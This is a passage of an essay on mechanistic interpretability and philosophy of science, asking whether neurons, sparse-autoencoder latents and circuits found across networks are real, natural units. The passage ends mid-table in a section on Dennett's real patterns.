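Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that much of the reported trend comes from how similarity is measured. Wide layers score as similar even when unrelated if there are few inputs relative to dimensions. Deep models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair, so depth alone can raise the score. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the inputs of one model so that pictures no longer matched their captions, repeated the entire search for the best pair of layers, and counted only agreement above what the shuffled data produced.

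They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure that compares all the distances in a layer, but stayed near 0.85 on the overlap of nearest neighbours. Models are increasingly similar in which things are neighbours, but not in how far apart those things are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports a link between performance and similarity only for the neighbour measure.

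Even perfect agreement of this sort would be little evidence that two networks share units. Rotating a layer's activations preserves every distance, and therefore every neighbour, but can replace all the axes, so two layers could have identical neighbours without sharing any neurons.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses similarities between pictures to derive dimensions that are more like units. For each of 162 image models, the researchers measured how similarly the model represented 22,248 pictures of objects, then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every picture a score of zero or more. They matched dimensions one-to-one between models and subtracted a chance baseline obtained by shuffling the pictures.

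Universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, where 1 means that every other model has the same dimension. Repeated runs on the same model reached a median of only 0.84, so 0.54 is higher than it seems. People who looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension could find no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped objects by what they were, such as animals or food. Dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to that model's similarities as the universal ones did.

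### Shared data, shared architecture or the world

Networks may agree because they learned from the same data, because they have the same architecture, or because both picked up some structure in the world that any good data would record. Only the last would make their common units natural kinds in the way that chemical elements are. Changing one factor at a time should separate them:

| Experiment | If shared data is the cause | If shared architecture is the cause | If structure in the world is the cause |
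|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, data from an independent source | Agreement falls | Agreement remains | Agreement remains |
| Same data, different architecture | Agreement remains | Agreement falls | Agreement remains |
| Same architecture, no training | No agreement | Some agreement | No agreement |

Some recurring neurons clearly exist because of the architecture. Softmax forces an attention head to attend to something even when it has nothing to contribute. Gurnee and colleagues found that heads often attend to a marker at the start of the text, where the typical head in GPT-2 medium adds a vector about 19 times smaller than usual. Certain neurons seem to switch a head off by pushing its attention to this marker. Such a switch is a kind of part in transformers, as a valve is in pumps, but it corresponds to nothing outside the network, and an architecture without softmax would not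 need it.

Mahner and colleagues ran versions of all three experiments on their dimensions. Differences in architecture, training objective, training data and size did not explain which dimensions were universal, and untrained networks scored near zero. This rules out architecture alone as the cause. The evidence against training data is weaker, because nearly all the models learned from photographs that people chose to take, and comparing models can't reveal the effect of something they all share.

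*What, Where, and How* had a similar limit. It examined two models in each of two languages, so it could separate differences between models from differences between languages. But the models differed in training text, architecture and random initialization, and according to the paper, isolating the cause would require varying these one at a time.

Data and world are the hardest pair to separate, because networks learn about the world only through data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, remarks that if the insides of networks mainly reflect the structure of data, then people who study networks may be studying that structure. Comparing pictures with text helps because they record the world differently, but people produced both. Better evidence comes from Mahner and colleagues' study, in which models with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity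 of cells in a part of the macaque visual cortex that responds to objects. The macaques had not learned from the internet, though they did see pictures that researchers had selected.

A simulated world would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could write down its regularities, record it once as images and once as verbal reports, and add a false regularity to the images alone, such as a watermark on every picture of a boat. A unit for boats that appeared in networks trained on either record would reflect the simulated world. A unit for the watermark should appear only in networks trained on the images.

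Philosophers have objected to inferring what is real from agreement between networks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but argues that they cannot converge to the probability distribution over events, which Huh and colleagues treat as the underlying reality, because that distribution is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. A detector that fires for every horse and also for cows at dusk may be a horse detector that makes mistakes, or a detector of horses-or-cows-at-dusk that makes none. As with "grue", finding the same detector in a hundred networks does not settle which it is, because all hundred fire on the same things and so fit both descriptions.

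### Whether networks must learn human concepts

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that a network must use human concepts to do a human task. The units that recur across networks may therefore not match familiar concepts, though people often assume they will. A network that tells sweaters from shoes could use the shapes that define them, cues that people also use, such as shoelaces, or cues that people ignore, such as a texture typical of sweaters. It could also use accidents of the data set, such as the background. Any of these might give the right answers.

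Some of the evidence that networks use such cues comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. Adding invisible noise to a picture of a panda made one classifier label it a gibbon. Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who concluded that networks rely on patterns that predict well on new pictures but that people do not use. Freiesleben speculates that useful concepts of this sort probably outnumber human ones.

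Such patterns can also recur across networks. An image altered to fool one network often fools others trained separately, which suggests that they share some unfamiliar features. Mahner and colleagues' results are evidence against this, since their most universal dimensions were the easiest to name. But 50 dimensions per model is a coarse description that could easily miss fine textures. The two findings are compatible if networks share both broad categories that people recognise and small cues that they do not.

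Freiesleben connects this with Quine's inborn sense of similarity. If networks arrived at human concepts without that sense, this would suggest that concepts come from solving hard prediction problems. If they did not, human concepts might be conventions, or might depend on things people do besides predicting, such as acting in the world.

Freiesleben also holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it takes away the concept's contribution to the network's predictions. Evidence for concepts in single neurons has often met only the first condition, and loosely. In one well-known method, a neuron counted as matching a concept if the area of the picture where it was active overlapped with the area people had marked by as little as 4%.

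Most methods for matching units between networks test only whether the units are active on the same inputs. The 2025 study of GPT-2 also ablated universal neurons, but this can show only that a neuron affects its own model's predictions, not that its partner in another model does the same job. To test that, one could ablate both partners and compare which predictions get worse. If ablating a neuron for Canadian places makes one model worse at predicting "Toronto", and ablating its partner makes the other model worse only at predicting French words, the two neurons have different functions even though they are active on the same inputs.

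## Whether units depend on the method that finds them

Researchers can test whether a unit belongs to the network or to the method by applying different methods to the same network. If the methods divide it into different units, the difference must come from the methods or from how researchers used them. A comparison between two networks is harder to interpret, because the networks may really differ in their units.

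### Robustness

Philosophers of science call a thing robust when several independent methods detect it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, traces the idea to Aristotle and treats robustness as a criterion of reality. We take a table to be real mainly because we see and feel its edges in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. Corfield (2008), in *Mathematical Robustness*, notes that the robustness of Jupiter's moons was in dispute when Galileo invited leading astronomers to look through his telescope, because nobody then had another way to see them.

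In the best-known example from physics, several methods of measuring Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance) agree. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon's view that such agreement would be a miracle if matter were not made of atoms and molecules.

Wimsatt describes the general procedure in four steps:

1. Examine a variety of independent ways to detect, measure or derive something.
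2. Look for whatever stays the same across their results.
3. Work out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain any failures to agree.

Agreement between methods is evidence that a unit is real because independent methods seldom make the same mistake. Suppose a method reports 90% of a network's real units and 20% of the false candidates it examines. Given 100 of each, it reports 90 real units and 20 false ones, so about 82% of its reports are correct. A second method with the same error rates and independent errors would confirm 81 of those real units and only 4 of the false ones, so about 95% of the units that both methods report would be real. If the second method made exactly the same mistakes as the first, it would confirm all 90 real units and all 20 false ones, and the figure would stay at about 82%.

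Wimsatt regards mistaken assumptions of independence as the most serious danger, and gives an example from evolutionary biology. In the 1970s most theorists doubted that natural selection acts strongly on whole groups of organisms. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, and nearly all predicted that it would rarely matter, but his own experiments with flour beetles showed a strong effect. The models had looked independent, but each made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, and five models made all of them. Every one of these assumptions counted against group selection. One, for example, was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups.

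Full independence between methods may be unrealistic. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that one defence of robustness relies on a kind of probabilistic independence between models that scientists can't achieve in practice. A more modest approach is to identify the errors two methods could share and treat their agreement as evidence against only the other errors.

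### Why two sparse autoencoders are not independent

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer are like Wade's twelve models. They receive the same activations and assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions. If they also use the same loss, any bias in it affects both. One such bias is the preference for merged latents, which Jin and colleagues trace to losses that consider each input separately. A latent that merges "short" with "starts with S" could therefore appear in every dictionary and still be a product of the loss.

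Wimsatt did not write about neural networks, but his third step suggests a list of what different comparisons can establish:

| Methods compared on one network | What they still have in common | What agreement would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries with different random starts | Text, size and loss | An accident of the starting weights |
| Dictionaries of different sizes | Text and loss | An effect of dictionary size |
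| Dictionaries trained on different text | Size and loss | An effect of the text |
| A dictionary and parameter subcomponents | A preference for few active parts | An effect of studying activations without the weights |
| A dictionary and single neurons | The text used to interpret them | An effect of the dictionary's training |

When methods are this similar, disagreement between them is more informative than agreement. If the network's structure determined the units, two nearly identical methods should find the same ones.

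Researchers can also change the loss on purpose. Jin and colleagues added a penalty on similar latents that are active in the same batch of inputs, which discourages spreading one feature over several latents. Splitting and absorption both fell, while the reconstructions stayed about as accurate as before. Cao and colleagues built a hierarchy into the dictionary, so that a specific latent can be active only when its more general parent is. Their dictionaries contain many more coherent pairs of general and specific latents than ordinary ones. This is useful if the network organises its features in a hierarchy, but the dictionary's hierarchy is weak evidence that the network does, because the researchers imposed it.

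### Canonical units

Leask and colleagues say that, to settle the question, a dictionary would have to provide a canonical set of units. Such a set is unique, with no alternative versions; complete, leaving nothing out; and atomic, with no unit that breaks down into smaller ones. Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would meet all three conditions.

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by stitching, which means moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A reconstruction is a sum with one term for each active latent, so a researcher can add or remove terms. If adding a latent makes the smaller dictionary's reconstructions more accurate, the latent carries information that the smaller one lacked. If it makes them worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstructions now include it twice. Testing every combination would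 take too long, so they classed a latent as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest of eight GPT-2 dictionaries, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error was 3.29, compared with 2.52 for the larger one. On other text the gap was narrower (2.70 against 2.23). The smallest dictionary had therefore missed something, not just described it more coarsely.

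Interpretability researchers already knew that one latent in a small dictionary can split into several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, had split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. Among the latents that did have counterparts, Leask and colleagues also found some in the larger dictionaries that each resembled several in a smaller one. These looked like combinations of simpler latents, a pattern called feature composition.

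A sparse autoencoder's latents can be broken down by training a second sparse autoencoder, called a "meta-SAE", on their directions. One meta-SAE with 2,304 entries described each of 49,152 latents using about four entries. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

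Given descriptions of the components that the meta-SAE found for a latent, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. However, the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so much of what makes the Einstein direction distinctive may lie outside the named components. The meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder itself, so it has the biases of that method.

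Philosophers do not usually require natural kinds to be atomic. Water is a standard example, although every molecule of it contains hydrogen and oxygen. An "Einstein" latent could also be a real unit if later layers respond to its direction in ways they do not respond to famous German scientists in general. Ablation could test this, but breaking down the direction alone cannot. The fact that the direction can be broken down is stronger evidence against the claim that larger dictionaries come closer to the smallest parts than against the claim that the latent is a unit.

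Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and did not test very large dictionaries, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Six latents or nine

Leask and colleagues use a made-up network that represents coloured shapes to show how composition arises. Each picture contains one circle, square or triangle, coloured red, green or blue. Suppose the network has a separate direction of length one for each colour and each shape, all at right angles to one another. Its activation for a blue square is then the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions.

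A dictionary can describe these activations with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, or with nine, one for each combination. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly when colour and shape always have a strength of 1. The usual L1 penalty on each picture is 2λ with six latents and about 1.41λ with nine.

The same arithmetic produces feature absorption, but here the sparsity term favours the merged latents even though colour and shape are independent in the data.

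The two descriptions differ once the activations vary more. For example, a vivid colour in one picture might give "blue" a strength of 2 while "square" has a strength of 1. The six latents still reconstruct the activation exactly, with a penalty of 3λ. The single latent for blue squares must give both parts the same strength, so its best reconstruction is 1.5 of each, with a squared error of 0.5 and a penalty of about 2.12λ. If λ is 0.1, the six latents have the lower loss, at 0.30 against 0.71. If λ is 1, the nine latents have the lower loss, at 2.62 against 3. The researcher's choice of λ therefore determines how many units the dictionary finds in the same activations.

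Dictionary size can also affect which units are found. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary needs 20 latents to represent each property separately and 100 to represent each combination separately. A dictionary with 50 latents is too small to represent every combination separately, but a larger one can do so and end up with a less general description.

Two reasons outside the loss favour the six latents. The six are more projectible, because if the training pictures never included a green circle, they would still reconstruct one exactly, while the merged latents would have to add a wrong colour or shape. Removing all information about blue would also require ablating one of the six latents but three of the nine.

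### The same data with a different random start

Researchers choose a dictionary's size deliberately but draw its starting weights at random. To measure how much these weights matter, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their starting weights and received the text in the same order.

One study compared two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. It paired the latents one-to-one, once by the directions they read and once by the directions they write. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 42% of latents met this standard, and the share was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B.

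Even with nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to describe. For example, one dictionary had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in tests. The most similar latent in a second dictionary, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A clear description therefore does not guarantee that another run will produce the same latent.

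The overlap also depended on the settings, falling with dictionary size and the number of active latents allowed per input, and rising with longer training. Dictionaries trained with the standard sparsity penalty overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest latents, which may be why earlier studies of smaller GPT-2 dictionaries had found more than 90% overlap. Paulo and Belrose attribute the incomplete overlap to the loss function's many local minima, and conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose activations, not a list of the features the network truly uses.

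A much larger experiment had less discouraging results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random start. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

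Masking the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than masking four times as many unstable ones. The four-to-one ratio roughly compensates for the unstable latents' lower firing rate. The unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable latents.

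Gerasimov and colleagues also examined where the unstable directions lie. Individual directions change from run to run, but together they cover much the same region of activation space. This is the ambiguity of coordinates again, since two runs can settle on different pairs of axes for the same plane. But by a standard measure the region takes up about 60% of the available dimensions, and even two random regions of that size would overlap a good deal.

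In Wimsatt's terms, the region is a better candidate for a robust unit than the directions inside it. Wimsatt describes similar cases in biology, where a system has firm outer boundaries but different ways of dividing it give very different parts. People then tend to declare that the whole is more than the sum of its parts. Interpretability researchers can draw the milder conclusion that the region should be reported as one unit when repeated runs find the same region but different directions within it.

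Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new dictionary from the stable latents. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and trained the dictionary briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and was more stable. This method removes chance effects of the random initialization, but it would not remove a bias in the loss.

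### The case for atomic features

In October 2026 three researchers at Cornell University offered a reply to these results. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a network's representations can have one correct set of basic features even though dictionaries keep disagreeing. They start with a postulate, a version of what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis:

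f(x) = z₁(x)·a₁ + z₂(x)·a₂ + … + z_M(x)·a_M

Here f(x) is the activation for an input x, each a is a fixed direction, and each z is the nonnegative strength of one feature. There may be far more features than dimensions, but at most K of them are present in any one input. The directions must also be different enough that two different lists of K strengths never produce the same activation. Otherwise nobody could recover the features from the activation, even in principle.

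Peng and colleagues then prove a uniqueness theorem, which they also checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. It needs a condition they call richness, which requires every combination of K features to occur somewhere, with strengths that vary freely. Under that condition, suppose that a rival dictionary describes all the activations exactly and its directions are just as distinguishable. The rival must be the same dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, if any of these holds:

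- it has the same number of entries and uses the same number per input
- it uses fewer entries per input
- it has fewer entries in total and never needs as many as 2K for one input

They call the features in this dictionary atomic. A larger dictionary that uses K or more entries per input can still differ, so the theorem establishes uniqueness only among economical dictionaries.

They explain the idea with a game of inventing vocabulary. A person who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk could save a word by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need another word that cancels the sidewalk, so their vocabulary would be no smaller and their descriptions would be longer. The reason to have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" grows stronger as the scenes become more varied.

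The activations in the coloured-shapes example are not rich, because the strengths are always 1 and nothing is red and blue at once. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, and the nine-latent dictionary can describe them exactly while using fewer latents per picture than the six-latent one. Once the colour can be more vivid than the shape, the nine-latent dictionary can no longer describe the activations exactly with one latent per picture. Whether real activations are rich in this sense is an empirical question, and language may contain many pairs of features that seldom or never occur together.

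### Why small dictionaries could still find atoms

The uniqueness theorem applies to complete and exact dictionaries, which nobody has. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle, for dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. Such a dictionary recovers each atom that is common enough compared with all the atoms that do not fit, provided that it uses the right value of K, its loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and each atom in any pair sometimes occurs without the other. Larger dictionaries recover a longer list of the most common atoms.

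Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i². The combined frequency of all atoms after the first m is then roughly proportional to 1/m. Suppose also that, for a dictionary with m entries, the guarantee covers only atoms at least as common as all of those combined. A dictionary with 10,000 entries is then guaranteed to recover about the first 100 atoms, and one with 40,000 about the first 200, so the number of guaranteed atoms grows more slowly than the dictionary. The real theorem includes an unknown constant that could make these numbers smaller, but Peng and colleagues found that simulated dictionaries recovered far more atoms than it guarantees.

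The principle explains why dictionaries differ, since each has room for a different number of atoms and is trained on text in which different atoms are common. It also makes predictions that contradict the usual view of sparse autoencoders. Many latents in small dictionaries should persist in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different text should share many latents. If specific latents replace a general one as dictionaries grow, the general one should return in a still larger dictionary.

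### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mostly for use in search. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors for 90 million texts. They counted two directions as matching if their cosine similarity was 0.7 or more.

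In the dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 73% of latents for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by when they were active instead of by direction gave 60% and 66%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. Larger dictionaries kept about as many broad latents as smaller dictionaries and added rarer latents. By contrast, k-means clusters became smaller as their number increased.

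To test the prediction about different text, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections, including one with only Wikipedia-based data and one with none. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in another dictionary. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Typically about 1% of its directions matched, and at most 15% did. So similar data alone are not enough to make two sets of directions match. Still, all the dictionaries used the same kind of loss, and even in the best-matched pair, 41% of latents had no counterpart.

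The most surprising result is that the general latents return. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of inputs that activated the Gemini dictionary's "starts with a" latent.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of those cases instead of the general latent, a pattern called feature splitting. In the largest, the general latent was again active on nearly all of them, alongside specific latents that each responded to 75% to 87% of the cases with their own beginning. On average, across tests with word beginnings, places and species, dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents were best at recovering both general and specific categories.

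Peng and colleagues suggest that small dictionaries learn "molecules", directions that mix several atoms that often occur together. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate latents in the largest dictionary. The "Einstein" latent could also be a molecule. But the analysis uses the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for atoms, so it can't show that they are atoms, and a dictionary ten times larger might split them further.

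They also extracted 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents, such as "potatoes" and "hash browns", from the largest Gemini dictionary. They based the pairs on correlations between activations, so Cao and colleagues' warning applies, since latents that are active together can have nothing else in common.

### How far the reply goes

The theory depends on a well-chosen sparsity, and nobody knows the right value for a real model. The disappearance of the "starts with a" latent is an example, since the dip went away when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest. They infer that feature splitting may come mainly from limits on active latents that are too tight. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries had between 35 and 44 active latents on average at every size, while Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries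 grew. The compositions in GPT-2 might therefore partly reflect a limit that was too tight for the larger sizes.

Paulo and Belrose's results complicate this explanation, because their dictionaries overlapped less when they allowed more active latents. The findings need not conflict, since one study varied the random start, the other mostly varied size and text, and the two used different kinds of vectors. But a researcher who finds disagreement can always say that the sparsity was wrong, much as someone looking for universal features can always ask for a larger network. To make the theory easier to refute, researchers would have to choose the sparsity in advance by some independent rule and then measure the agreement.

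Peng and colleagues have also tested only embedding models, and they name the residual streams of language models as a natural next step. A text's final embedding is meant to be compared with other embeddings, but a vector in the middle of a language model is used in many later computations, so it may have a different structure.

Finally, the postulate describes what an activation is made of, but not the computation the next layer performs on it. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are atoms, but the next layer's weights respond only to their sum. The atoms would correctly describe the activations, but an explanation of the network's behaviour would need a single unit for blue squares. Researchers can study how the next layer uses the atoms by testing causal boundaries, but not by checking whether dictionaries agree.

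### Neurons as a different instrument

Neurons offer a check from outside this family of methods, because finding them does not require training a second network. They depend on no random initialization except the network's own, and there is no dictionary size to choose. But finding the same neurons every time does not show that the network's computations respect the boundaries between them, so further evidence is needed.

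Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, provide some. This is the full study behind Transluce's finding that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of latents. They used a standard test of grammar on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the model has to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like" with a verb that agrees with the right noun. For each candidate circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb:

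faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

"Nothing" means that all the parts under study have their average values. If the preference for the correct verb is 4 with the whole model, 0 with nothing and 3.6 with the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, removing the circuit and keeping the rest. If the circuit is good, the score in this test is near zero.

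About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, matching circuits made of latents. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier work because of two choices of method. Researchers had often measured the output of a layer of neurons after a matrix had mixed it back into the residual stream, where the individual axes have no special meaning. Measuring the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap closed when Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. So the results depended on the method even for neurons, which can be identified without extra training.

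Neurons also have the advantage of representing a layer's activations completely. A dictionary reconstructs activations imperfectly, so circuits made of latents often need an "error" term for whatever the dictionary missed. This term can affect the output as much as any latent, but it has no description.

The most useful result for robustness is a replication. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Using cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers, they found six groups of latents, including groups for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital. Arora and colleagues studied a different model using only neurons, and the 23 neurons they selected fell into the same six groups. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of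 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

This is better evidence than agreement between two dictionaries, because neurons and transcoders do not share a training loss. But the two findings are not fully independent, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand from 257 with high scores, using automatic descriptions, and already knew which groups the earlier study had found. The interventions partly guard against this, since a mislabeled neuron should not change the answer in the way its label predicts. Intervening on five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected, but intervening on the group for the general idea of a state did not.

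Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for people to interpret easily, and call for principled ways to cluster them. Any clustering method would also require choices, including how many groups to make. A simple test of the Dallas groups would be to give all 257 descriptions to several people who have not seen the earlier study, ask each to sort the neurons, and compare their groupings with one another and with random ones.

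## Whether units depend on the question asked

Several people could sort the 257 neurons from the Dallas question into different groups without anyone making a mistake. Someone who wants to know how the model gets from a city to its state would look for different groups than someone who wants to know why it answers with the name of a city. Carl Craver argues that such differences in purpose affect every division of a system into mechanisms, including the mechanisms that, on Boyd's account, hold a kind's properties together.

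### Craver's argument

Anyone who defines a kind by its mechanism must be able to tell one mechanism from another. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Craver argues that convention unavoidably helps determine which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

A mechanism is always a mechanism for something, so its boundaries depend on what is being explained. The heart, for example, pumps blood and also makes the sounds a doctor hears through a stethoscope. An explanation of the pumping includes the muscle and the electrical signals that set its rhythm, while an explanation of the sounds is mostly about the valves snapping shut and the tissue that carries the noise to the chest wall. Nothing about the heart itself makes either list the single correct list of its parts.

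The number of mechanisms can also depend on how finely they are described. Psychiatrists might trace major and minor depression to one mechanism or, with a more detailed description, to two. Craver argues that including only the details that make a causal difference doesn't solve this problem, because every detectable detail makes some difference and someone still has to judge which differences are too small to matter.

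Causes and diseases also don't match one to one. People catch HIV through sex or shared needles, but the virus then attacks the immune system in the same way. Late syphilis has a single cause but can damage the heart in one patient and the brain in another. An official who wants to prevent infections has reason to group cases by how people caught the disease, while a doctor has reason to group them by how it affects the body.

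### Whether looser accounts escape

Later critics argue that Khalidi's and Slater's accounts both face the problem, even though neither relies on mechanisms in the strict sense.

Khalidi treats a kind as a node with many effects in a causal network. But one can draw the same causal process in several ways. Suppose that gold behaves in some respect exactly alike at 20°C and 21°C. A diagram could have one node for gold, with temperature as a background condition. It could also have one node for "gold at 20°C or 21°C", or a separate node for each temperature. All three diagrams describe the same facts, but they contain different numbers of nodes and arrows, so they give different kinds. Khalidi's distinction between core and derived properties doesn't settle which nodes are kinds. Uranium-238 decays into thorium-234, so the thorium's properties derive from the uranium's, yet nobody concludes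 that thorium is not a kind.

A diagram of a neuron can likewise have one node for its output, or separate nodes for strong positive and strong negative values, as in Cammarata's count of poles.

Slater requires only that properties stay together under the circumstances that matter, and accepts that the inquiry determines which ones matter. His account also leaves out causes, so it gives no reason to expect that a property newly found in one member of a kind will appear in the others. In 2013 the biologists Malcolm Burrows and Gregory Sutton reported that young planthoppers, a kind of jumping insect, have tiny interlocking gears on their hind legs that synchronise the legs in a jump. Finding gears on one of these insects is a good reason to expect them on others, because something that intricate must have a cause that the others probably share. Likewise, a researcher who finds something unexpected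 in one induction head can expect it in the next only by assuming that a common cause produced it in both.

### One behaviour, one boundary

Craver wrote about biology and psychology, but his argument also applies to circuits in trained networks. To find a circuit, researchers choose a behaviour, a set of inputs and a way to measure success, and changing any of these can change which components the circuit includes.

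Wang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary", and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. They measured the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". This difference ignores any part of the model that raises both scores equally, for instance by recognising that a name should come next. The table shows how much that can matter.

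| Part (invented figures) | Adds to "Mary" | Adds to "John" | Adds to "the" | Effect on "Mary" minus "John" | Effect on "Mary" minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The circuit consists of components A and C if the question is why the model says "Mary" rather than "John", but of A and B if the question is why it says "Mary" rather than "the". Whether D belongs to either circuit depends on how much error the researcher will accept. Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim is that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, endorse it and add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

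### Many divisions, all of them real

John Dupré accepts all the divisions in cases like this. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), he defends "promiscuous realism", the view that there are many equally legitimate ways to divide the world into kinds. Botanists of the time put onions and garlic in the lily family, but cooks do not group them with lilies. The cook's grouping depends on the chemistry of flavour and the botanist's on relationships between plants. Both rest on properties that the plants have regardless of what anyone thinks, and each supports predictions that the other does not. Calling only one of them real would require ranking the botanist's interests above the cook's, and no property of the onion justifies that ranking.

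On this view, a head that began as an induction head and later came to represent whole tasks can belong to two kinds. It counts as an induction head for someone studying training and as a task head for someone predicting the model's answers.

The main worry about Dupré's view is that it counts too many groupings as kinds. Shoppers in Japan pay very different prices for Echizen crab and Matsuba crab, which are the same species. The names indicate where the boats landed them. The distinction is factual and useful to shoppers, but people still say it isn't a real difference between crabs. They seem to mean that it serves one narrow purpose. Dupré's view can accommodate this because it allows some kinds to be more natural than others. A neuron that helps explain hundreds of behaviours would then be a more natural unit than a set of parts that explains one comparison on one prompt, much as a species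 is a more natural kind than a crab brand.

### Patterns that shorten a description

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a stricter test. A pattern in some data is real if a description that uses it is shorter than a point-by-point list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. The description may contain errors if it is short enough to make up for them.

Suppose a unit fires on 40 of 1,024 tokens and we want to record which ones. Specifying one token's position takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a rule for predicting where the unit fires makes mistakes, we can correct it by listing the positions where it fails.

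| Description (invented figures) | Bits to state it | Errors | Bits to correct the errors | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
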